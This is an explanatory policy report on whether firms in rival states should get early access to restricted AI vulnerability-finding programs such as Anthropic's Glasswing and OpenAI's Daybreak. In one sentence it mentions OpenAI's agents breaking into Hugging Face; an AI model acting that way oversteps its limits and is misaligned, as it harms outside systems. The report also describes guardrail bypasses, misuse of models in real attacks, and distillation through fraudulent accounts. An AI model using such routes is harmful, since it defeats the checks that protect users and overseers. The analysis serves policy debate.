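# Should vendors in rival states get early access to AI security tools?

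## Restricted AI security tools and the vendors outside them

AI models have become so good at finding security flaws in software that the companies behind them hesitate to sell that skill to everyone. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), began *restricted-access programs*, in which they give their strongest models for this work to selected defenders before, or instead of, releasing them to the public. The participants whose names or countries are public come almost entirely from the United States and countries friendly to it.

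Chinese companies make routers, cameras and telecom equipment that people use on every continent, and programmers in China and Russia maintain open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) that goes into Western products. A flaw in this equipment or code puts users at risk wherever they live. The question is whether its makers should also get the new tools early, or at least hear about the flaws.

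A *rival state* here is a country that the program's home government treats as an adversary. For American programs, that mainly means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A *rival-state vendor* is a software or device maker that is based in such a country or controlled by owners there. The label depends on who runs the program. If a Chinese company set up a similar one, Cisco and Microsoft would be rival-state vendors, and much of the argument would still apply.

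### From flaw to patch

A flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the vendor does not know about it or has not fixed it. Someone who finds one may write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine, steal data or take control. An attacker can then use the exploit. A defender often writes one to prove that the flaw is real, then reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Under the usual practice, *coordinated disclosure*, the finder publishes the details only after a patch is out or a deadline has passed.

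After receiving a report, the vendor's engineers check whether the flaw is real and how bad it is, then write, test and release a patch. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, a shared identifier for the bug. Users then have to install the patch, and many take years or never do it, especially on a router kept out of sight. Releasing the patch also adds some danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, then target users who have not updated.

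*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its program, describes one flaw that went through most of this sequence. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls, among other things. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers patched it. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the report that doesn't reveal its contents but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew and when.

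A model like this speeds up discovery and exploit-writing for attackers and defenders alike. An attacker then needs one exploit that works against one machine within reach, while defenders have to report, check and patch every serious flaw and get the patches installed, with much of that work still done by hand. Faster discovery therefore favors defenders only if they find the flaws first and can keep up with the repairs. A vendor without the model is at a disadvantage in finding flaws first, since someone else may be scanning its products with a better tool.

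### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, all of them American. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the project's AI model. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

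Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. It also announced that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries would join, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

Glasswing no longer stands alone. In October Anthropic merged it into a program with three levels of access, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

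- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply, as can organizations.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorized attacks on systems, to test them. Only organizations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is for organizations that test things like power grids and flight systems. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government, and the existing Glasswing members move into this level.

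The access levels differ a lot in what a user can get out of the model. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's results from a test of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of the 50. An argument against giving a Chinese vendor Red Team Access may therefore not hold for Defense Access.

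Anthropic also lists grounds for rejecting an applicant. It considers whether it can verify who the applicant is, what the work is and whether the end customers are mainly military, intelligence or police. It also weighs the organization's legal environment and the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels access to it. Anthropic names no country there, but a vendor in a rival state would most likely fail on these last grounds, even if its own engineers are honest.

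The count of flaws has grown a great deal since June. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because only 33 organizations supplied the partner data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. These are the company's own figures, and The Next Web pointed out around the June expansion that outside researchers had not had the access needed to check its claims. Some outside evidence of the increase comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that the number of high- and critical-severity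 CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement.

Repairs lag far behind findings. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, 217 of them marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some of the reports were also of little use to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic, it knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

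The partners seem to have done better, with over 9,300 patches by October. But Todd warns that the ledger and the partner survey are separate datasets and not directly comparable, and fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how much they had patched. It is therefore still a guess that owners who run the model on their own code fix more than maintainers who receive reports from outside. If true, this would matter a lot for the choice between giving vendors the model and only telling them about flaws.

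### Daybreak

OpenAI's counterpart grew out of a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* dates the scheme's launch to February 2026. OpenAI now uses the name Daybreak for the whole set of security products and the access levels within it. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many requests that look like preparation for an attack, and the main benefit of vetting is "reduced refusals" of such requests.

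Under OpenAI's posted rules as of the end of November 2026, individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower access level, which is for defensive work such as checking flaws and analyzing malware. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security testing and gives access to the specialized cyber models. The strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, also requires separate approval. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for users who have only Blue access.

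OpenAI also requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, but meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Reviewers weigh identity, risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. The rules list no eligible or barred countries and set no size threshold. A vendor in Shenzhen therefore has little basis for predicting the outcome, though the term "risk considerations" gives reviewers broad discretion to refuse.

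Cost probably doesn't keep out the organizations that OpenAI wants to include. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes this as a global initiative.

Accounts differ on how freely either company chooses its participants. CNBC reported in July 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to decide which organizations get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official told CNBC that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

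### Who is inside, and who could qualify

Anthropic has not published the full list of its June participants, as SecurityWeek noted. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. It also lists organizations reported by the Financial Times, including Samsung, SK hynix, SK Telecom, the identity-management company Okta, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. None of the known participants is a vendor from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The unpublished names could include one, but that would be very surprising.

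Access has also been uneven for organizations in friendly countries. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA lost its access in June, when a US export directive shut down some versions of Mythos, while early users such as Cisco kept theirs. The first group included no Indian companies. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and belonged in the program, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026). Indian organizations joined in the June expansion, and in November an email company from Jaipur announced that it had the latest restricted model.

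Nasscom's argument was about reach, and Anthropic explained its own choice of partners the same way. It wrote in June that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This describes the group rather than setting a formal entry rule, but it is the closest thing Glasswing has had to a public selection test.

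Some outside vendors would meet Anthropic's threshold of 100 million people. WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent, has more than a billion users. A large maker of phones, home routers or mobile-network equipment could plausibly pass 100 million too, though how many people one attack would hurt depends on the flaw. The threshold applies wherever people live, although an American company might reasonably feel less responsible for WeChat's users, most of whom are in China, than for American hospitals. Tencent would therefore qualify if reach were the only test, but it isn't among the known participants. The likely reasons are worries about diversion and compelled access.

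### What to share, and with whom

The term "rival-state organizations" covers at least three kinds of candidate: vendors, open-source maintainers and government agencies. A vendor such as Huawei or the camera maker Hikvision controls its own code and can ship a fix to its customers. An open-source maintainer may be one volunteer in Russia or China whose code is used in thousands of other people's products, including American ones. Anyone with a good model can already scan that code, so denying the maintainer access hides nothing and mostly slows the repair. A government agency writes little of the software it worries about. It would use the model to protect public networks or to pass on warnings, as the Korea Internet & Security Agency presumably will with the access that The Korea Times (2026) reported in June. Staff at an agency in a rival state may also have colleagues whose job is to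 break into foreign networks.

What the insiders could share varies just as much. *Tool access* means use of the model itself. Both companies forbid work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test, and Anthropic retains data by default to monitor for misuse, but a model that can examine the vendor's code can still examine anyone's.

*Notification* means telling a vendor about specific flaws in its own product without giving it access to the model. This gives away much less than sharing the model would, but until the flaws are patched, anyone with the list could exploit them as zero-days. If a flaw is in a shared open-source component, other companies' products have it too. Glasswing partners have apparently been free to notify outsiders only since May 2026, when Anthropic loosened a nondisclosure agreement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site relaying a report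 in Computing UK.

A finished patch requires the least from the recipient. Outsiders can write one for open-source code because they can read it. For the closed software inside a camera or a router, usually only the maker can produce and distribute the fix, so outsiders can rarely supply patches for the devices that people worry about most. A possible intermediate option is for a contractor to run the model for the vendor. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to run the model on a customer's code and return only a findings report or the repaired code, so the customer never gets access to the model. A rival-state vendor could in theory be such a customer if it were willing to show its source code to an American contractor and the US government allowed it.

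There are four positions on these choices. Supporters of exclusion would keep rival-state organizations out entirely, because tools that help them secure their own products could also help their governments attack everyone else's. Supporters of access would admit at least the vendors and maintainers whose code matters most, because unfixed flaws in that code harm users all over the world. Supporters of notification would have program participants scan rival-state products and tell the makers what they find, without giving them access to the model. The fourth position is to sort countries into tiers by how much the home government trusts them and give each tier different terms. Access has roughly followed this pattern so far, going first to American companies and then to friendly countries.

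## The case for keeping rival-state organizations out

Before Mythos existed, Anthropic already refused customers in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had extended the ban to companies elsewhere controlled by Chinese owners. Its reasons also apply to security tools, and US officials and members of Congress have added their own. Most of what they have written concerns AI laboratories and chips, so applying it to a router maker that wants to check its own firmware takes some extrapolation.

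The argument has four steps. Nobody can confine the model to the user's own code. A company under a rival state's law can't refuse that state's security services. The model's answers can help train a competing model. A head start is useful only while the other side lacks the same capability.

### The model works on any code

Anthropic's rule against working on other people's systems is hard to enforce because code doesn't come with proof of who owns it. A camera maker could buy a competitor's camera, copy the software off it and upload that as its own. Even a vendor that works only on its own products might learn of flaws in shared components such as Linux, which American products use too.

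In June 2026 Anthropic gave a similar reason for not releasing Mythos-level models to the public. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. Ten days later the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had learned of a way around the guardrails on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. That is the administration's side of a dispute, but any plan for limited access would depend on such guardrails.

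Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that a Chinese attacker had already used Anthropic's models in a series of attacks on real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI's advantage was that it could try many approaches. Lohn thinks AI could greatly increase the number of targets China can pursue, though he called this risk "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

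This step has become somewhat weaker since June. The safeguards on Anthropic's Defense Access level stopped most attacks in the company's own test, so a version with tighter limits might be safe to offer more widely. But the test was about carrying out attacks, and Defense Access users are still allowed to check whether a flaw is real. Confirming a flaw in somebody else's router saves an attacker a lot of work.

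### What a government can demand

Vetting mostly checks who applicants are and what they plan to do. Anthropic argues that passing such a check isn't enough for a Chinese company, because its government can force it to share data or cooperate with intelligence services "regardless of where they operate or of the personal preferences of the individuals" who work there. Analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, also pointed senators to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

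The risk of state compulsion is probably the hardest part of the case to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. An engineer in Shenzhen may want only to fix her company's routers, and may pass every check, but her employer could still have to hand her findings, or her login, to a state hacking team. Even without a secret order, China's rules on reporting flaws to the government add to the worry.

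This step in the argument rests on what Beijing could demand, and Anthropic's post gives no example of a vendor that passed on security findings under such pressure. Some members of Congress seem to see little difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* quotes a letter in which two committee chairmen described Chinese AI models as "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The letter concerned American companies that use Chinese models, but people who hold that view are unlikely to trust a Chinese vendor with an American model.

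### Training on the answers

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. They had allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, and moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also competes with all three laboratories, so its claims call for some caution.

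With security tools, the fear is that a participant could collect thousands of worked examples of how a strong model finds flaws, then use them to train a Chinese model that has no safeguards. Anthropic listed security research programs among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Such data collection might also be harder to detect inside a security research program, because Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and an honest scan of a large codebase probably looks similar.

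The risk of distillation depends on the vendor. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei train AI models, so giving their security teams accounts would mean giving accounts to competitors. A small camera company does not train such models, but it could pass its transcripts to someone who does. A cap on usage would help, since even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, took more than 150,000 exchanges. Exclusion makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. All three laboratories ran their campaigns while Anthropic was already excluding them.

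### A lead measured in months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition with China, describes what might have happened if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first. The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them together, and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly to have "breathing room" to set rules for AI and partly so their defenders can secure more of their systems. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has called for limits on distillation for much the same reason, to "keep our advantage over our adversary" (from the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*).

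Some officials wanted to limit access even among friendly organizations. The White House opposed a plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It objected because of the potential for misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing down the government's own use.

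On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards.

Supporters of exclusion see this forecast as a reason to hurry. If defenders have less than a year, they argue, each month in which they alone have the model is valuable, and it would be foolish to give that up to protect one Chinese company's routers. But the same forecast can make exclusion look futile. If comparable models will be widely available by next summer, keeping a vendor out delays its government by months at most. Routers and cameras left unfixed in the meantime will still be in people's homes when criminals get the tool too.

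The right reading depends partly on who catches up. Anthropic wrote about "many other AI companies", and these could be American companies with their own safeguards, in which case the lead over China would last longer than the window. Lohn said in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, assuming that the government tightens controls on chips and stops distillation. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the thinking behind Anthropic's whole paper to religious dogma and accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

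The value of a head start also depends on what defenders do with the time. A short one could be very valuable if they fixed most of the flaws they found, but repairs lag far behind discoveries. Lohn supports giving defenders the models early, but he also warns that AI shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an attack. He argues that finding flaws quickly and installing patches slowly could supply America's adversaries with "a deluge of intrusion tools", and keeping Chinese vendors out does nothing to prevent this.

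Another drawback Lohn mentions is that China has to steal Mythos to learn what it can do, because outsiders can't try it. AI companies are even more tempting targets because they have thousands of unfixed flaws on file. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the June order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, who did not identify the group or explain how it got access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the order.

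### The request in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted a closed-door *Track 2* dialogue in Singapore. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks that often prepare for official ones. At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to change its policy so that China could have Mythos, and Anthropic refused.

The New York Times first reported the story in May, shortly before Trump went to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. Other outlets followed, including Telecomlive in *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* and a Taiwanese newspaper, the Liberty Times (自由時報), in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026). They all report that the request was refused and that it alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. According to a Ukrainian account, Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ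 до Claude Mythos*, the request did not formally come from the Chinese government.

According to Telecomlive, US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and some in the administration took the request as more proof that China would use any channel to get American AI. None of the three retellings gives evidence for the approval. That week, Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* reported that Anthropic had refused to give "Beijing" access. The article did not mention a think tank.

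The officials may well be right. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reports that Chinese officials were asking why Anthropic denied their country access for normal purposes. But approval from Beijing would show only that China wanted the model, not why. The same Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China. Laurie Chen of Reuters described concern that attackers would use it to get into Chinese software and financial systems. A government with that fear would want Mythos to protect its banks, but it would also want Mythos if it planned to break into other countries' banks.

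The episode is therefore weak evidence about China's intentions. It is also weak evidence about how a narrower proposal would be received, because the request was apparently to give China the model, not to let one vendor scan its own products under supervision. Anthropic's ownership rule would probably have led to the same answer.

### Vendors, maintainers and agencies

All four steps apply to a large vendor such as Huawei. It writes closed software whose origin Anthropic can't easily check, it must obey Chinese law, it trains AI models, and its government would gain from a shorter American lead. The case against a small device maker is weaker on distillation but otherwise much the same.

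The argument is much weaker for a lone maintainer in China or Russia. The project's code is public, so Anthropic could compare an upload with the published version and refuse anything else. It could also easily cap one person's scans at a level that would be of little use for training. The security services can still pressure an individual, who may have less protection than a big company. But they would learn little from a capped scan of public code that they couldn't find out themselves. The argument remains strong if the maintainer gets an unrestricted account.

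Supporters of exclusion can make their case most easily for state agencies, because an agency is already part of the state and doesn't have to be compelled to help it. Some agencies protect hospitals and power grids, but an outsider cannot reliably ensure that the model stays with the people who do that work.

Two of the steps apply only to tool access. A vendor that receives a report about a flaw in its own camera can't use the model to search other companies' code, and a handful of reports is too little to train on. The concern about compelled disclosure still applies, because a government could demand the report and use the flaw before the vendor fixes it. That head start matters less here, since the report reveals one flaw and doesn't provide the ability to find more. Someone who accepts every argument for withholding Mythos from a Chinese camera maker can therefore still favor telling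 the company about a flaw in its cameras.

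## The case for giving them access

A camera maker that receives a report about one flaw can fix that flaw, but with access to the AI model itself, it could search all of its firmware (the software built into a device), repair what it found and check the next version before selling it. Supporters of access argue that this would protect customers in other countries too. If a company in Hangzhou closes a hole that lets strangers watch video from its cameras, a clinic in Brazil and a warehouse in Ohio can install the same fix as a school in China. Denying the company access leaves all of them exposed for longer.

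Usually only the maker can fix a closed product. It has the source code, the readable text of the program, while outsiders mostly have to work backwards from the compiled version on the device. Its engineers know which other models contain the same mistake. The maker also holds the signing key, a secret number used to mark updates as genuine. Many devices reject any update without that mark, so an American researcher could write a working fix for a Chinese router and still have no way to get it onto other people's routers.

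The model would also help vendors with the slowest part of the job. Anthropic says the constraint is now "verifying, disclosing, and patching" what models like Mythos find, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test*. Glasswing partners use the model to write patches, check new releases and rebuild old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. A vendor that only receives reports has to do all of this by hand or with a weaker model. This is probably the best reason to give vendors access instead of only notifying them.

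Firmware may need the maker's help more than other software does. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) explains that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and that medical device firmware and industrial control systems fall outside that range. It says early access makes sense for the largest vendors of familiar software, because they can patch before adversaries catch up. It doesn't discuss Chinese vendors, but if the model is weaker on obscure firmware, engineers who know that firmware could supply much of the knowledge it lacks.

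### What exclusion costs

A vendor that can't use Mythos will use something else. One candidate is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). It is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it has nearly caught up at finding bugs, though it trails the best American models in general reasoning and some of Zhipu's claims have not been independently verified. The ChinaTalk episode *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a Zhipu co-founder expects China to have a Mythos-class model before the end of 2026, while the think tank IAPS forecasts February 2027.

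American restrictions may speed up this shift. After the June export order, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, told Fortune (2026) that the ban was "a great move for China", which already has its own chips and software. The shift also harms security, because Anthropic can monitor what its customers do with Claude, but no outsider can monitor a model that a vendor runs on its own machines. However, good Chinese models weaken the case for access, because the better GLM-5.2 is, the less a vendor's customers lose when Anthropic turns the vendor away.

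Exclusion also makes it harder for Anthropic to present Glasswing as a program for all defenders, since its own argument for including vendors based on their reach would admit some Chinese ones. "Aligned defenders" would be a more accurate term for the current participants. It comes from the Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows*, which calls for such defenders to share security information across borders. Even people in friendly countries have become wary of depending on an American company's choices. An Indian commentary, *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, suggests that India might be safer with more open-source resources.

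### Who argues for access

Hardly anyone outside China seems to argue publicly for giving rival-state vendors the full model. Several writers who sound as if they do are asking for something else.

In April the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign*, called on the United States and China to work together to keep this capability from criminals and terrorists. He set out a three-step plan by Craig Mundie, a former research and strategy director at Microsoft. The first step is to release such models only to "the most responsible governments and companies". The second is to spread defensive tools among "the good actors" while there is still time. Friedman doesn't say whether the good actors could include a Chinese company. He names China only in the third step, in which the United States, China and others would build protected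 spaces inside networks where trusted companies and governments could move their critical services.

Robert Wright (2026) made a related argument later that month in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*. He was replying to Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, who had said that dialogue would never stop states from hacking each other and that the problem was unlike a pandemic. Wright answered that it was very much like one, because autonomous hacking programs could destroy infrastructure in both countries. Both men may be right, since states will go on spying but would all still lose if criminals shut down their banks. That shared interest is a reason to fix routers everywhere, but Wright complains that officials don't discuss international agreements, and he does not ask for Chinese companies to be given accounts.

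Others want the two governments to guard the technology together. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would give up American chip controls in return for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue states and terrorists, according to Newser's *Op-Ed*. Gal Tal-Hochberg, who runs the company Beacon Security, similarly argues in CSO Online's *What happens when China's AI catches up to Mythos?* (2026) that both countries may gain more from controlling these systems together than from fighting over them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* lists several more calls for cooperation, but none, as summarized there, includes access for vendors. Joint control would mainly keep the tools from third parties, which is very different from giving them to a vendor such as a camera maker.

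Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist, argues in Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* for giving the tools to as many defenders as possible, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this with open-source software and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), which strengthen everyone's security even though they expose weaknesses. He cites estimates that China's best models are roughly three to eight months behind, so he sees little time to waste. But he has American and allied defenders in mind. He also writes that wide access does not rule out targeted limits on China, and he wants tighter enforcement of chip controls.

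One could extend Ferren's reasoning to a Chinese router maker. If better defenses justify some leakage, and American homes contain the company's routers, then helping it might be worth the risk too. Ferren doesn't make this argument. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* doesn't either. It objects that tiered access leaves out defenders "not lucky enough to be selected" but describes China as an adversary.

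Chinese officials have mostly complained about American restrictions without proposing terms for access. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that in September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The Commerce Ministry offered talks based on "equality and mutual benefit", according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). Neither statement, as reported, mentions access for vendors. Stan's *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026) reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure.

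Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed releasing future models in tiers based on their power and risk. But it also accused the United States of trying to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reported. A Chinese vendor that asked Anthropic for approval would be accepting something much like that order. The think tank's request in Singapore therefore remains the clearest known Chinese bid for access, and it apparently came without safeguards.

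### Access with conditions

Weaker forms of access are easier to defend. In a supervised session, the AI company's staff would run the model on the vendor's code and hand over only the findings and suggested repairs. The vendor would have no login to pass on, couldn't search a competitor's product and would see too little output to train a model on. It would still learn about unfixed flaws in its own products. Supervision would also take up skilled staff's time, so it would suit a few large vendors better than hundreds of small ones.

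The vendor would also have worries. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, says concern is growing in China that American AI companies could share customer data with their government or military, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. A supervised session would give an American company the source code of Chinese equipment and a list of its unfixed flaws, so Chinese users could fear American intelligence agencies for the same reason that Americans fear Chinese ones.

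Code-limited access would let the vendor operate the model itself, but only on code that the AI company had approved. Proving that the vendor owns the code is difficult. The AI company could require the source code, compile it and compare the result with firmware that the vendor already sells. A company that had copied the software off a rival's camera would usually fail this check, because it would have only the compiled version, which would not match its own products. However, an exact match can be hard to achieve in practice, even from the right source code.

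Even if a vendor uploads only its own firmware, that firmware contains shared components such as Linux. The AI company could report flaws in these components to their maintainers before telling the vendor. It would also have to cap usage and hide much of the model's reasoning, or the vendor could collect training data by running the model on its own firmware.

A third option is to admit a vendor's foreign subsidiary. TP-Link, which makes home routers, shows how hard it can be to decide which companies are foreign. In 2024 two leaders of the House Select Committee on China called its "unusual degree of vulnerabilities and required compliance with PRC law" disconcerting, according to Krebs on Security's *Drilling Down on Uncle Sam's Proposed TP-Link Ban* (2025). TP-Link says that it is an American company based in Irvine, California, and that it has made its products for the US market in Vietnam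 since 2018. If the committee leaders are right about the number of flaws, the company is hard to trust, but its products especially need a security scan.

A rival-state vendor's subsidiary can have its staff, servers and contracts in another country, where local courts can enforce the rules. This protects against the rival state serving an order directly on the staff who have access. It protects less against an order to the parent company, which can replace the subsidiary's managers or demand results. If the engineers who can fix the firmware work in Shenzhen, the findings have to be sent there anyway. Anthropic currently bars any subsidiary more than 50 percent owned by companies from restricted countries. An Anthropic executive expected this policy to cost more than $100 million in revenue, according to Ming Pao's *Anthropic擴大限制華企用旗下AI* (2025).

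### Reciprocal access

Under a reciprocal arrangement, Chinese vendors could use American models and American vendors could use Chinese ones on similar terms. Each government would then have something to lose if it abused the arrangement. Some informal help has already gone from China to the United States. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at a Chinese university.

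A formal exchange looks distant. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that China was considering limits on foreign use of its best models, partly because of concerns about Mythos. ChinaTalk's guests expect a Chinese version of Glasswing to go first to ministries and central state-owned companies, so Cisco would presumably have to wait. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the official US-China dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He is not reported to have mentioned sharing models.

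Reciprocity would also leave the risk of state pressure in place and add a second government that could apply it. Cisco may be as reluctant to upload its source code to a Chinese laboratory as Huawei is to upload its code to Anthropic. China also has less to offer as long as American models are better.

Exchanging access for flaw reports might be a more even trade. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes China's security researchers as highly productive members of the international community that finds flaws in other people's software, and examines how Chinese regulation affects the supply of their reports. Beijing could let them report freely to foreign vendors in return for supervised scans of Chinese products. Neither government appears to have proposed this.

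### An honest vendor under orders

The hardest objection is still that a state can put pressure on an honest vendor. For example, in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of programs use, to its maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry directly and promptly, according to the Atlantic Council. Other companies probably saw the suspension as a warning.

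Supporters of access can't promise that a vendor will resist such pressure, but they can limit what it has to hand over. After a supervised session, the vendor would have only a list of flaws in its own products. The AI company would have the same list and could set a deadline for publishing it, so a flaw would not stay secret for long even if the vendor were ordered to leave it open.

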